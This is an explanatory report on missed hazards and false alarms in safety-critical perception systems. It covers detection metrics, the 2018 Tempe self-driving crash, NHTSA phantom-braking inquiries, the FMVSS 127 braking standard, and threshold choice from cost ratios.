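# Missed obstacles, false alarms and human review in safety-critical perception

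## Detectors, thresholds and the two kinds of error

A hazard detector takes in images or other sensor data and reports the dangers in them. For a car, the danger may be a pedestrian or a tyre lying in the road; in breast screening it is a tumour, and in airport security a weapon in a bag. The detector can fail in two ways: a miss is a real hazard that it does not report, and a false alarm is a report of a hazard that does not exist. The two errors are rarely equally harmful, and adjusting the detector to make one rarer makes the other more frequent. Designers therefore have to choose how many errors of each kind to accept, and whether a person should check the detector's reports before anyone acts on them.

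### From a camera frame to a report

A camera behind a windscreen captures one frame showing the road, a car ahead, and a tyre lying in the lane.

A detector of known classes sorts the pixels of this frame into categories such as road, car and pedestrian. Rottmann, Hüger and colleagues (2019) describe the usual method in *Detection of False Positive and False Negative Samples in Semantic Segmentation*. For every pixel, the network outputs a probability for each class and picks the most probable one. Connected pixels of the same class form a segment, which counts as one object. The tyre belongs to none of the classes, but the probabilities for each pixel still add up to one, so the network assigns the tyre's pixels to a class it does have, perhaps road.

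An anomaly detector scores how much each part of an image differs from the training data, without identifying the object. Researchers call unfamiliar inputs "out-of-distribution". Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside the conditions the detector's designers planned for. A rare sign within those conditions may also be unfamiliar, because the training data held too few pictures of it.

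The simplest anomaly score reuses the known-class network. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark of road images, defines a pixel's score as one minus its highest class probability. Suppose a pixel on the tyre gets 0.45 for car, 0.40 for road and 0.15 for everything else. Its score is 0.55. A pixel of plain asphalt with 0.98 for road scores 0.02. At a threshold of 0.5, only the tyre pixel passes; at 0.6, neither does. The benchmark's default procedure then joins neighbouring pixels that passed into regions, discards regions under 50 pixels on its obstacle images, and reports the rest. The size limit acts as another threshold. It removes specks that would have been false alarms, but on other roads it would also remove a real object so distant that it covers only 40 pixels.

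The score is not the probability that an obstacle is present. Chan and colleagues note that networks of this kind tend to be overconfident even about types of object absent from their training data. The network could just as well have classified the tyre as road with probability 0.97. The tyre's score would then be 0.03, close to that of the asphalt, and no usable threshold would separate the two.

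An unfamiliar object is not always a hazard. An odd vehicle parked off the road is an anomaly but poses no danger, while a stationary car in the lane is very dangerous even though it is familiar. Partly for this reason, Chan and colleagues keep two sets of images, one for finding unfamiliar things anywhere in the scene and one for finding any object on the road, familiar or not.

### Four outcomes from one set of counts

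Once the threshold is set, every case falls into one of four categories. The figures below are invented and assume 10,000 frames, 100 of which contain a hazard.

| | Hazard present | No hazard | All frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector reports a hazard | 90 (true positives) | 99 (false positives, or false alarms) | 189 |
| Detector reports nothing | 10 (false negatives, or misses) | 9,801 (true negatives) | 9,811 |
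| All frames | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The other measures are ratios of these numbers. Recall, called sensitivity in medicine, is the share of real hazards that the detector reports, 90 out of 100, or 90%. The miss rate is the remaining 10%. The false-alarm rate is the share of hazard-free frames in which the detector reports a hazard, 99 out of 9,900, or 1%, and specificity is the other 99%. Precision is the share of reports that are correct, 90 out of 189, or 48%. Prevalence is the share of all frames that contain a hazard, 1%.

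A detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate can still be wrong in more than half of its reports when hazards are rare. Recall is calculated only from hazards, and the false-alarm rate only from non-hazards. Precision is calculated from all the detector's reports, both correct and false, so it depends on how common hazards are. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) illustrates this with 20 cases. When 10 are positive, a classifier with recall of 0.6 and a false-alarm rate of 0.4 has a precision of 0.6. When only 5 are positive, precision drops to 0.33, although the two rates stay the same.

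A "case" may be a frame, a pixel or an object, and the choice changes the error counts. Rottmann and colleagues count an object as missed only if the detector's output does not touch it at all, while Chan and colleagues require a minimum overlap. On their 388 road obstacles, the best of eleven methods missed 136 and reported 151 false regions at a required overlap of 25%. At 50%, the same output counted as 177 misses and 158 false regions. Chan and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for objects, because calculating one would require dividing by the number of absent objects, which cannot be counted. One can instead report precision or the number of false alarms per image, which was roughly one for every two images here.

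### Moving the threshold

Lowering the threshold makes the detector flag more cases, including some hazards it would otherwise have missed and some harmless ones. This change cannot raise the miss rate or lower the false-alarm rate.

In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) measured both errors for two anomaly detectors, ODIN and SNGP. Both detectors used networks trained to sort small photographs into ten classes, such as aeroplanes and trucks. The unfamiliar images included house numbers and photographs from Tiny ImageNet. Each detector ran at a strict threshold, which let it flag 5% of familiar images, and at a looser one.

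| Detector and threshold | False alarms on familiar images | House numbers missed | Tiny ImageNet photographs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN, strict | 5.00% | 50.92% | 4.30% |
| ODIN, looser | 19.56% | 17.00% | 0.46% |
| SNGP, strict | 5.00% | 4.95% | 14.11% |
| SNGP, looser | 16.22% | 0.77% | 3.19% |

Loosening ODIN's threshold cut the share of house numbers it missed from about half to about a sixth, but nearly quadrupled its false alarms. SNGP at its strict setting missed fewer house numbers and raised fewer false alarms than ODIN at the looser threshold. No threshold gives ODIN the same result, because lowering its misses to 5% would raise its false alarms above 19.56%.

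On the Tiny ImageNet photographs, though, the order is reversed. At 5% false alarms, ODIN misses 4% and SNGP misses 14%, so which detector is better depends on what it has to find. The false-alarm column is the same for both kinds of unfamiliar image because it depends only on the familiar ones. For a car, this makes false alarms much easier to measure than misses. Ordinary driving supplies any amount of data on false alarms, but the miss rate depends on objects that may not be in any dataset. Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024), in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, warn that a small sample gathered in advance cannot guarantee the miss rate, because the unfamiliar inputs may change after deployment.

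### Two curves that record the trade

A detector's operating point is its pair of error rates at one threshold. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the operating points for all thresholds, with the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and recall on the vertical. A detector that is better throughout has a curve closer to the top left corner. The area under the curve equals the chance that a randomly chosen hazard scores higher than a randomly chosen non-hazard. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

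A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall for the same thresholds. Its baseline varies with prevalence, because a detector that guesses at random has a precision equal to the prevalence. For the invented frames above, that would be 0.01. Papers on road perception usually report the area under this curve as "average precision".

Researchers disagree about which area suits rare hazards. Saito and Rehmsmeier favour precision-recall, on the ground that a ROC curve can look excellent while most of the reports are wrong, and Chan and colleagues make it their main pixel measure because anomalous pixels are so scarce. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject rarity as a reason. They prove that both areas average the false-alarm rate over the same thresholds, namely the scores of the real hazards, and differ only in the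 weights:

ROC area = 1 − average of FA(t)

Precision-recall area = 1 − (1 − π) × average of FA(t) / R(t)

Here t is the threshold, FA(t) is the false-alarm rate at that threshold, π is the prevalence, and R(t) is the share of all cases that the detector reports. For the invented frames, the precision is 1 − 0.99 × 0.01 / 0.0189, or 0.48, as worked out earlier. R(t) is very small at high thresholds, so dividing by it gives false alarms there a lot of weight. Fixing a ranking mistake therefore increases the precision-recall area most when the mistake is among the top-scoring cases, while the ROC area increases by the same amount wherever the mistake is.

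A detector misses the hazards to which it gives low scores. McDermott and colleagues conclude that where misses do much more harm than false alarms, a measure should favour correcting mistakes at low scores, however rare the hazard is. This is a reason not to rely on the precision-recall area for road obstacles, but it does not fully support the ROC area either, which gives mistakes at low scores no extra weight. Saito and Rehmsmeier are still right that an operator needs the precision at the chosen threshold to know how many reports to believe. A car runs at one threshold, while both areas average over many that nobody would use. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both error rates at a fixed threshold alongside any area, and choosing that threshold without looking at the test hazards. Researchers commonly set a new threshold for each test set, which a car on the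 road cannot do.

### What a small rate means over an hour

A camera that takes 10 frames a second produces 36,000 frames an hour, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per frame means 36 false alarms an hour, or one every 100 seconds on average. Reducing that to one an hour would require a rate of about 0.003%.

Suppose that each hour of driving brings one real obstacle, in view for two seconds, or 20 frames. With 90% recall, the detector reports it in 18 of those frames. It also makes 36 false reports in that hour, so a third of its reports are correct. If an obstacle appears only once in ten hours, the same detector makes 18 correct reports and 360 false ones, and its precision falls below 5%.

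These calculations count frames, and successive frames are similar. A shadow that sets off a false alarm in one frame will probably do so in the next, so 36 frames with false alarms may come from only a few incidents. Pixel rates are even harder to convert into alarms. In Chan and colleagues' obstacle images, obstacles cover 0.12% of the pixels and the rest of the evaluated road covers 39%. A detector that found 95% of the obstacle pixels and wrongly marked 1% of the other road pixels would have a pixel precision of about 23%. It is impossible to tell from the rate alone whether that 1% is one large phantom object or dozens of specks.

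### Two meanings of "false positive"

In road-anomaly papers, the anomaly is the "positive", as in the table of outcomes above. In many papers on out-of-distribution detection in general, the familiar case is the positive, which swaps true positives with true negatives and false positives with false negatives.

| What happens | Anomaly is "positive" | Familiar case is "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| Detector flags an anomaly | True positive | True negative |
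| Detector passes an anomaly as familiar (a miss) | False negative | False positive |
| Detector flags a familiar case (a false alarm) | False positive | False negative |
| Detector passes a familiar case | True negative | True positive |
| "False positive rate at 95% true positive rate" | False-alarm rate when 5% of anomalies go unreported | Miss rate when 5% of familiar cases set off an alarm |

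The last row matters most because papers of both kinds report that figure, usually as FPR95. Chan and colleagues define it as the share of non-anomalous pixels that a method wrongly marks as anomalous when it finds 95% of the anomalous ones. Vishwakarma and colleagues instead define a false positive as an unfamiliar input that the system accepts as familiar, and they cite rates of 60% to 96% on a common benchmark. Those rates mean that the detectors miss most anomalies, though a road engineer might read them as rates of false alarms.

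Recent papers differ on whether familiar or unfamiliar samples count as positive. *LARAD* (2026), a road-anomaly paper, presents FPR95 as a measure of false alarms at high recall, while *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) treats familiar samples as positive. In *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023) found studies that cite one another and switch between the two conventions without saying so. Some sources mix the two. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) defines the figure as unfamiliar samples taken for familiar ones, then describes it as a propensity for false alarms. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of medical-imaging benchmarks, defines unfamiliar cases as positive but sets the threshold so that 95% of familiar data is classified correctly. Taken literally, its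 false positive rate would always be 5%, so the reported number is presumably a miss rate.

No formula converts one version of FPR95 into the other, because they describe different points on the ROC curve. ODIN's FPR95 on house numbers is 50.92% if the familiar case is positive. If the anomaly is positive, it is somewhere above 19.56%, but the exact figure can't be calculated from the published error rates. Readers can usually tell which version a paper uses by checking whether the 95% refers to anomalies found or familiar cases passed. From here on, "positive" always means hazard, and this report gives results from papers with the opposite labels as miss rates or false-alarm rates, depending on which they measure.

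## What missed obstacles and false alarms have cost on the road

An error rate doesn't measure how serious the mistakes were. In driving, that has to be judged from what followed real mistakes, including crashes after a car failed to respond to something in its way, and crashes, injuries or frights after it braked for nothing. The two kinds of mistake are recorded in very different detail. After a death, investigators reconstruct the car's behaviour to a tenth of a second, while needless braking usually leaves at most a complaint from the driver.

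### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had built the driving system into a Volvo sport utility vehicle, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in emergencies. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), includes a timeline drawn from the car's data.

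The car carried eight radars, eleven cameras and a lidar unit, which measures distance with laser light. The system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the car hit her, but it did not recognise her as a hazard until 1.2 seconds before impact.

The delay came from how the system predicted movement. It classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", then predicted the object's path from the usual goal of that class and the object's earlier positions. Whenever the class changed, the system discarded those positions. The system assigned no goal to an object classed as "other" and assumed it would stay where it was.

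| Seconds before impact | Car's speed (mph) | Class assigned | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Standing still, outside the car's path |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still, outside the car's path |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between standing still and moving along the next lane |
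| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still, outside the car's path |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the system reclassified her, it discarded the evidence that she was walking towards the car's lane. If a class lasted long enough to build up some history, the system predicted that she would travel along the lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do. It could use a pedestrian's observed speed to predict a crossing away from a crosswalk, but only while it kept classifying the object as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer past her on the right, the side she was walking towards.

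At 1.2 seconds before impact, that plan no longer worked, and the system could not avoid the pedestrian within its braking limits. Uber had capped automatic braking at 7 m/s², about three quarters of what the car could manage on that road, and the rate at which braking could build up at 5 m/s³. If avoiding a hazard required exceeding either limit, the system withheld braking for one second while it checked the hazard and calculated another path, or until the operator took over. Uber told NTSB that it had introduced this "action suppression" because it was concerned that false alarms would cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. The system did not alert the operator when the second began. When it ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

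The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of how much the one-second suppression of braking added to the impact speed (this is arithmetic, not an NTSB finding). At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at 43.2 mph, or 19.3 m/s, and had about 22 metres to go. If it had immediately braked at 7 m/s², its speed at impact would have been √(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22), which is about 8 m/s, or 18 mph. With the cap on how quickly braking could build up, 5 m/s³, the car would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s² and would have hit her before then, at about 35 mph. The suppression therefore added somewhere between 4 and 21 mph to the impact speed.

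Even those figures assume a second design change. The system did not brake hard when doing so could only make a collision less severe, so without the suppression it would still have sounded its alert and begun slowing gradually, just one second earlier. Uber changed the hard-braking rule after the crash.

The earlier seconds mattered more because the car could still have stopped short of the pedestrian. Within its own braking limits, it needed about 42 metres to stop from 44.6 mph, so it had to recognise the hazard about 2.2 seconds before impact (also a calculation). By then it had already been tracking her for more than three seconds. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes.

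The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might have prevented the death. Uber's system switched it off whenever the car drove itself, because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank competing commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement for the NTSB. The factory system began braking 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided her in 17 of them, mostly because slowing the car gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it cut the impact speed to below 10 mph. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so these results are probably optimistic. Still, the system was on sale to the public, so its makers also had to keep false alarms tolerable.

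NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road, because she was distracted by her phone, as the probable cause, rather than the suppression. Records showed that the phone was streaming a television show. She looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up again one second before it. NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or reduce the force of the impact. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators, Arizona's lax supervision of testing, and the pedestrian's crossing away from a crosswalk while under the influence of drugs. Uber had gone from two operators in each car to one, and it rarely checked the recordings that would have shown what that operator was doing. The suppression matters here because Uber made false alarms less disruptive by leaving the most urgent hazards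 to a person, without making sure that the person was watching.

### Braking for nothing

Uber had some reason to worry about sudden stops. In the 18 months before the crash, its test cars had 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The count doesn't show how many of those 25 followed needless braking rather than an ordinary stop.

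The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, investigated complaints that privately owned Teslas slowed suddenly. The inquiry covered about 695,000 cars from model years 2021 and 2022. NHTSA (2026) closed it on 29 June 2026 with about 25,900 reports and no identified collisions. In a typical report, the car lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, with no vehicle ahead in its lane. Many drivers described sunny roads with shadows across them. The cruise control and related driver-assistance features caused the slowing, not the emergency braking system. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override it, and the cars did not stop completely or leave their lane.

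NHTSA closed the inquiry, citing the "low demonstrated hazard to drivers", but added that the closure was not a finding that no safety defect exists. Part of the pattern in Tesla's data coincided with the company's switch in mid-2021 from combining radar with cameras to using cameras alone. Tesla released software updates aimed at the problem in early 2022. Reports later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026.

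Honda's record is worse. NHTSA (2022) opened its inquiry with 278 complaints and six alleged crashes involving the emergency braking on Accord and CR-V cars. Two years later, when NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis (EA24002), it counted 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that might relate to the defect. At least 46 of the injury incidents therefore involved no crash, and the braking itself presumably hurt the people inside. Daily Hornet's *93 Injuries Linked to Honda CR-V and Accord Phantom Braking* reports that the inquiry covers about 3 million cars and 2,876 complaints, with no deaths. NHTSA must conduct an engineering analysis before it can demand a recall. It is unclear whether the agency has since closed this one.

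NHTSA (2025) opened a further engineering analysis of two other Honda models, the Insight and the Passport. In both cases Honda suggested that some customers did not properly understand the system and its limits. Many of those customers reported that dealers could not reproduce the braking or told them it was normal.

| Inquiry | What slowed the car | Vehicles covered | Reports | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
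| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y, at closing in 2026 | Cruise control and related features | 695,000 | 25,900 | 0 |
| Honda Accord and CR-V, at opening in 2022 | Emergency braking | 1,732,000 | 278 | 6 |
| Honda Accord and CR-V, at upgrade in 2024 | Emergency braking | About 3 million | 2,876 | 47 |
| Honda Insight and Passport, at upgrade in 2025 | Emergency braking | 295,125 | 475 | 3 |

These counts do not give a rate of false alarms, because the reports don't include the distance driven with the system on. The counts are also unreliable, because many drivers never complain and publicity prompts others to do so. Complaints to NHTSA about the Teslas rose around the time of a recall, the opening of the inquiry and news coverage. The table has about 37 reports per thousand Teslas and about one per thousand Accords and CR-Vs, but this does not show that the Teslas braked needlessly 37 times as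 often.

The share of reports that involve a crash is also uncertain, because people who crash are more likely to complain than people who were only startled. Still, the gap between the two makers is hard to explain by reporting alone. If Tesla's reports had included crashes as often as those about the Accord and CR-V, there would have been more than 400 crashes. A more likely explanation is that the two systems brake differently. Emergency braking is meant to stop a car hard just before a collision, whereas the Teslas mostly lost part of their speed and their drivers quickly overrode the slowing.

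The public record doesn't include the average harm per miss or per false alarm, so the two can't be compared fairly. One unrecognised hazard killed a person, while 25,900 reports of needless slowing included no known collision. But that death is the worst outcome of a miss, and slowing without a collision is the typical outcome of a false alarm. Most misses probably do no harm either, because the driver sees the obstacle or the car happens to pass it, and nobody investigates those cases.

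Crash statistics give some indirect support for the asymmetry. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* cites an estimate from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that emergency braking halves front-to-rear crashes. US police recorded nearly 2.2 million rear-end crashes involving cars and light trucks in 2019, with 1,798 deaths. The 47 alleged crashes in about 3 million cars are a small harm compared with that benefit, even if the true number is several times higher. But these results come from systems that manufacturers had already set to brake late and seldom, so they do not show what would happen if manufacturers lowered the threshold.

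### When a false alarm is dangerous

On an empty road, a car that brakes for a shadow does little harm beyond alarming its occupants. The main danger comes from the vehicle behind. If two cars travel at the same speed and the second copies the first one's braking after a delay, the gap between them shrinks by a simple amount:

gap lost = speed lost by the first car × delay of the second driver

The speed lost is the deceleration multiplied by the time it lasts, so hard braking and long braking both use up the gap.

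Suppose one car is following another at a distance of 30 metres, both are travelling at 30 m/s (67 mph), and the second driver needs 1.5 seconds to react. These figures are invented, but many drivers keep a gap like this. If the first car slows by 15 mph, in the middle of the range in the Tesla reports, the gap shrinks by 10 metres and the cars don't collide. If it brakes at 7 m/s² for two seconds, it slows by 14 m/s and the gap shrinks by 21 metres, leaving 9 metres. If it brakes to a complete stop, the second driver would need a gap of 45 metres to avoid hitting it, so the cars collide.

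The formula assumes that the second vehicle can brake as hard as the first. In the two-second case, a loaded truck that can brake at only 4 m/s² would close the gap by another 10 or 11 metres, just enough to cause a collision. A wet road or worn tyres could have the same effect.

Speed matters because a faster car can slow down by more. When a car doing 20 mph stops completely, the gap to the car behind shrinks by about 13 metres, not 45. But drivers also follow more closely in slow traffic, so low speed makes a rear-end collision milder but not necessarily rarer. NHTSA closed the Tesla inquiry partly because the cars stayed in their lanes and did not lose enough distance to the vehicle behind to cause a collision, which fits this account. Its reasoning also depended on drivers cutting the braking short by pressing the accelerator, which can't be relied on if the driver is inattentive or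 the car has no driver.

A heavy truck that brakes falsely may also lose control. *The case for pumping the brakes on truck mandates*, from the truckers' magazine Land Line, describes how driver Carrie Moore's truck jackknifed on a snowy Michigan highway after its emergency brakes activated falsely. NHTSA has been investigating false braking in certain Freightliner trucks since 2023. Land Line's *NHTSA*, from November 2026, reports 18 complaints and says the inquiry is still open. Some of those trucks came to a complete stop in a travel lane. Tesla has drawn thousands of complaints, but a truck stopped on a fast road is far more dangerous than a car that has slowed by 15 mph.

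The harm from a false alarm depends on the road, the speed and the following distance, so no single ratio between that harm and the harm from a missed obstacle fits every case. A designer setting a threshold from this ratio would have to decide which conditions it covers, or let it change as the car drives. Frequent false alarms also lead people to ignore or disable a system, and crash counts don't include that harm.

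### A standard that limits both errors

US carmakers first fitted automatic emergency braking widely under a 2016 voluntary agreement. By 2022 about 90% of new cars and light trucks had it, but the agreement covered only speeds up to 25 mph, and most deaths and injuries happen above that. NHTSA therefore adopted a binding rule, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, in May 2024. The agency estimated that the rule would save at least 362 lives and prevent or lessen 24,321 injuries a year.

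The standard uses track tests to limit missed obstacles. A car must avoid any contact with a dummy vehicle ahead of it, at speeds up to 100 km/h (62 mph), and with a pedestrian mannequin. The pedestrian tests take place in daylight and darkness because 77% of pedestrian deaths occur in the dark. Outside the tests, the brakes must also respond to an imminent collision with a vehicle at speeds up to about 90 mph, and with a pedestrian up to about 45 mph.

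Two further tests check for false alarms. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those that cover roadworks. In the other, it passes between two parked cars. The system fails either test if it adds braking of 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) or more to whatever the driver applies. A system can therefore brake gently by mistake and still pass, which is sensible because the danger to following traffic comes from hard braking.

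Neither set of tests measures an error rate. A car can handle the steel plate and the parked cars correctly and still brake for the shadow of a bridge. Two prepared scenes give very little information about how often a detector will be wrong over the thousands of frames in an hour of driving. The no-contact tests use only vehicles and pedestrians. The standard does not cover a lost tyre or a fallen ladder, so a car could meet every requirement and still hit one.

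Carmakers petitioned NHTSA, objecting mainly to the no-contact rule (NHTSA, 2024). They asked the agency to allow contact at up to 10 km/h and to let a car pass if it succeeded in, for example, five of seven runs. Their trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, pointed out that only one vehicle in NHTSA's 2023 research could avoid contact at every speed and in every scenario, and that it still failed some runs of the hardest test. The group also cited tests of three vehicles in which the moment of braking varied by at least 0.15 seconds.

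That variation is a problem when one failed run is enough to fail the test. At 80 km/h (50 mph), a car covers more than three metres in 0.15 seconds. A car that fails one run in ten would get through 20 different runs without a failure only about one time in eight, so a manufacturer has to aim for a much lower failure rate. A five-of-seven rule, however, would accept a car that hit the target in two of its seven runs (29%).

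NHTSA rejected both requests. It argued that the law allows it to set standards that force technology to advance, and that a standard can be practicable even if no existing car meets every requirement. The vehicle that had come closest cost less than the market average. The agency also cited rapid progress in the insurance institute's tests, where the share of cars that avoided a stationary vehicle in every run at 70 km/h rose from 10% in the 2023 model year to 56% in the 2024 model year.

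The carmakers also argue that the rule will cause false alarms. In November 2026, John Bozzella, who leads the Alliance, predicted that the standard as written would make cars brake unpredictably and erratically, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a translated Reuters report.

Physics partly supports him. To stop short of a stationary object, a car must start braking at least v / 2a seconds before it would otherwise hit it, where v is its speed and a its deceleration. With hard braking of 9 m/s², this is about 0.6 seconds from 40 km/h and 1.2 seconds from 80 km/h. Doubling the speed means deciding twice as early, when the object is four times as far away and an attentive driver may still be about to steer around it. A manufacturer who adds a margin for variation in timing has to decide earlier still. With the same detector,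 earlier decisions will produce more false alarms.

The dispute is about how many more there would be and how harmful they would be, and neither side has published a measured rate. A better detector could reduce both missed obstacles and false alarms, and the insurance institute's figures suggest that some manufacturers have reduced misses. But those tests did not count needless braking, so part of the improvement may have come from cars that brake more readily.

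### The deadline in dispute

The standard was to apply to most new cars from 1 September 2029. The Alliance challenged it in a federal appeals court in January 2025, and the court put the case on hold the next month while the new administration reviewed the rule (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*). On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed delaying the standard by two years, to 1 September 2031, with one more year for small manufacturers. The 2029 date remains in law unless NHTSA finalizes the proposal.

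The agency's view of the technology has changed since 2024. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* quotes the agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, as saying that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". Preliminary tests of 2025 models showed that current systems still do not consistently avoid contact at high speed and in low light. In its notice, the agency said it was concerned that manufacturers might be unable to certify some vehicles and therefore unable to sell them.

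Safety groups oppose the proposed two-year delay to the automatic emergency braking standard. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, quotes Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which calls the delay unnecessary and dangerous to everyone on the road. If NHTSA is right that the standard would save 362 lives a year, a two-year delay would lead to more than 700 deaths (2 × 362 = 724). The number would be lower if manufacturers met most of the standard early, but the agency's tests suggest that many cannot yet do so for pedestrians at night, when most of the deaths occur.

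NHTSA had earlier estimated that the rule would cost $354 million a year and bring a net benefit of $5.82 to $7.26 billion over the vehicles' lifetimes. A large number of harmful false alarms would reduce that benefit. The agency has now asked manufacturers and the public to submit data within 60 days on how often cars brake needlessly and on the risks when they do.

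## Choosing a threshold from the ratio of the two costs

A designer who can say how many false alarms are as bad as one miss can find the best threshold with a short calculation. That number is the cost ratio, λ. Crash records don't determine λ for driving, but the calculation shows what threshold any given λ would require and what λ an existing threshold implies.

### The rule from expected cost

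Suppose a detector has picked out a dark shape in the lane, and the probability that it is a real hazard is p. Count the cost of a false alarm as 1, so that a miss costs λ. A report will be wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is 1 − p. Saying nothing has an expected cost of λp. Reporting is at least as cheap when

1 − p ≤ λp, which is the same as p ≥ 1 / (1 + λ)

If the two errors cost the same, λ is 1 and the threshold is 0.5. If a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.01, and at 999 times it is 0.001. A designer who chooses λ = 999 therefore accepts 999 false alarms for each real obstacle among the detections that just reach the threshold.

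Elkan (2001) set out this rule for classifiers that learn from data in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. He points out that it can be right to act on the less probable possibility, as when a bank refuses a large card payment that is probably legitimate. Only relative costs matter, so changing the unit of cost or adding the same amount to every outcome does not change any decision.

The derivation above assumed that correct decisions cost nothing, which isn't quite true on a road. Braking for a real tyre also exposes the car to the traffic behind. In Elkan's general form, each error counts only for the harm it adds to the correct decision in the same situation:

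λ = (cost of a miss − cost of a correct report) / (cost of a false alarm − cost of correctly reporting nothing)

In an invented example, hitting the tyre costs 500, braking costs 5 whether or not the tyre is real, and driving on along a clear road costs nothing. Then λ is (500 − 5) / 5, or 99. If the detector finds the tyre so late that braking can only slow the car before it hits, and a correct report therefore costs 255 instead of 5, λ falls to 49 and the threshold rises from 0.01 to 0.02, because the report prevents less harm. λ stays above zero because the slower collision is still less severe. Uber's rule against braking hard when this could only reduce a collision's severity effectively gave that reduction no weight.

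The ratio can also differ between cases. In Elkan's banking example, approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it, and refusing a payment is worth 20 dollars if it was fraudulent and costs 20 dollars in annoyance if it wasn't. With these figures, the bank should refuse a 100-dollar payment when the probability of fraud reaches about 15%, and a 1,000-dollar payment when it reaches just under 4%. A car's threshold could similarly depend on its speed, but it isn't clear in which direction, because missed obstacles and false alarms both become more dangerous as the car goes faster.

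### Rare hazards need stronger evidence

A threshold of 0.001 sounds as if the car would brake at the slightest suspicion. Whether it does depends on how rare hazards are, because p combines the evidence in the image with the prevalence, π. Bayes' theorem separates the two:

p / (1 − p) = L × π / (1 − π)

L is the likelihood ratio, which measures how many times likelier this evidence is when there is a hazard than when there is none. Putting the cost rule into this equation gives the likelihood ratio that a report requires:

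L ≥ (1 − π) / (λπ)

A high cost ratio lowers the bar and a low prevalence raises it. The table shows the required likelihood ratio, rounded.

| Prevalence of hazards | λ = 1 | λ = 100 | λ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9,999 | 100 | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 999,999 | 10,000 | 1,000 |

If hazards occur in one case out of 10,000 and a miss costs 1,000 times as much as a false alarm, the detector should still report a hazard only when the evidence is at least about ten times more likely with a hazard than without one. A value below 1, as in the top right corner, means the detector should report a hazard even when the evidence points somewhat against one.

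Training data can hide this effect, because developers often collect far more hazards than a car would meet in ordinary driving. Elkan gives a formula for correcting a probability when only the base rate has changed. Suppose half the training images contained an obstacle, and the detector gives a new image a probability of 0.9. The odds are 9 to 1, and the likelihood ratio is also 9 because the two groups were equally large. On a road where one image in 10,000 contains an obstacle, the odds become 9 to 9,999, and the probability is about 0.0009. With λ = 999, the detector should not report an obstacle. The correction assumes that images with obstacles look the same on the real road as in the training set, and that images without obstacles do too.

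Developers sometimes try to build the costs into the training set instead. Elkan shows that making a standard classifier with a threshold of 0.5 behave as if its threshold were 0.01 requires keeping only one in 99 of the hazard-free examples. Changing the proportion of hazard-free examples had little useful effect on the two families of classifier he examined, simple Bayesian models and decision trees, so he recommends training on the data as they are and applying the costs afterwards.

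A designer who has measured both error rates can also compare thresholds directly. The expected cost per case is

λ × π × miss rate + (1 − π) × false-alarm rate

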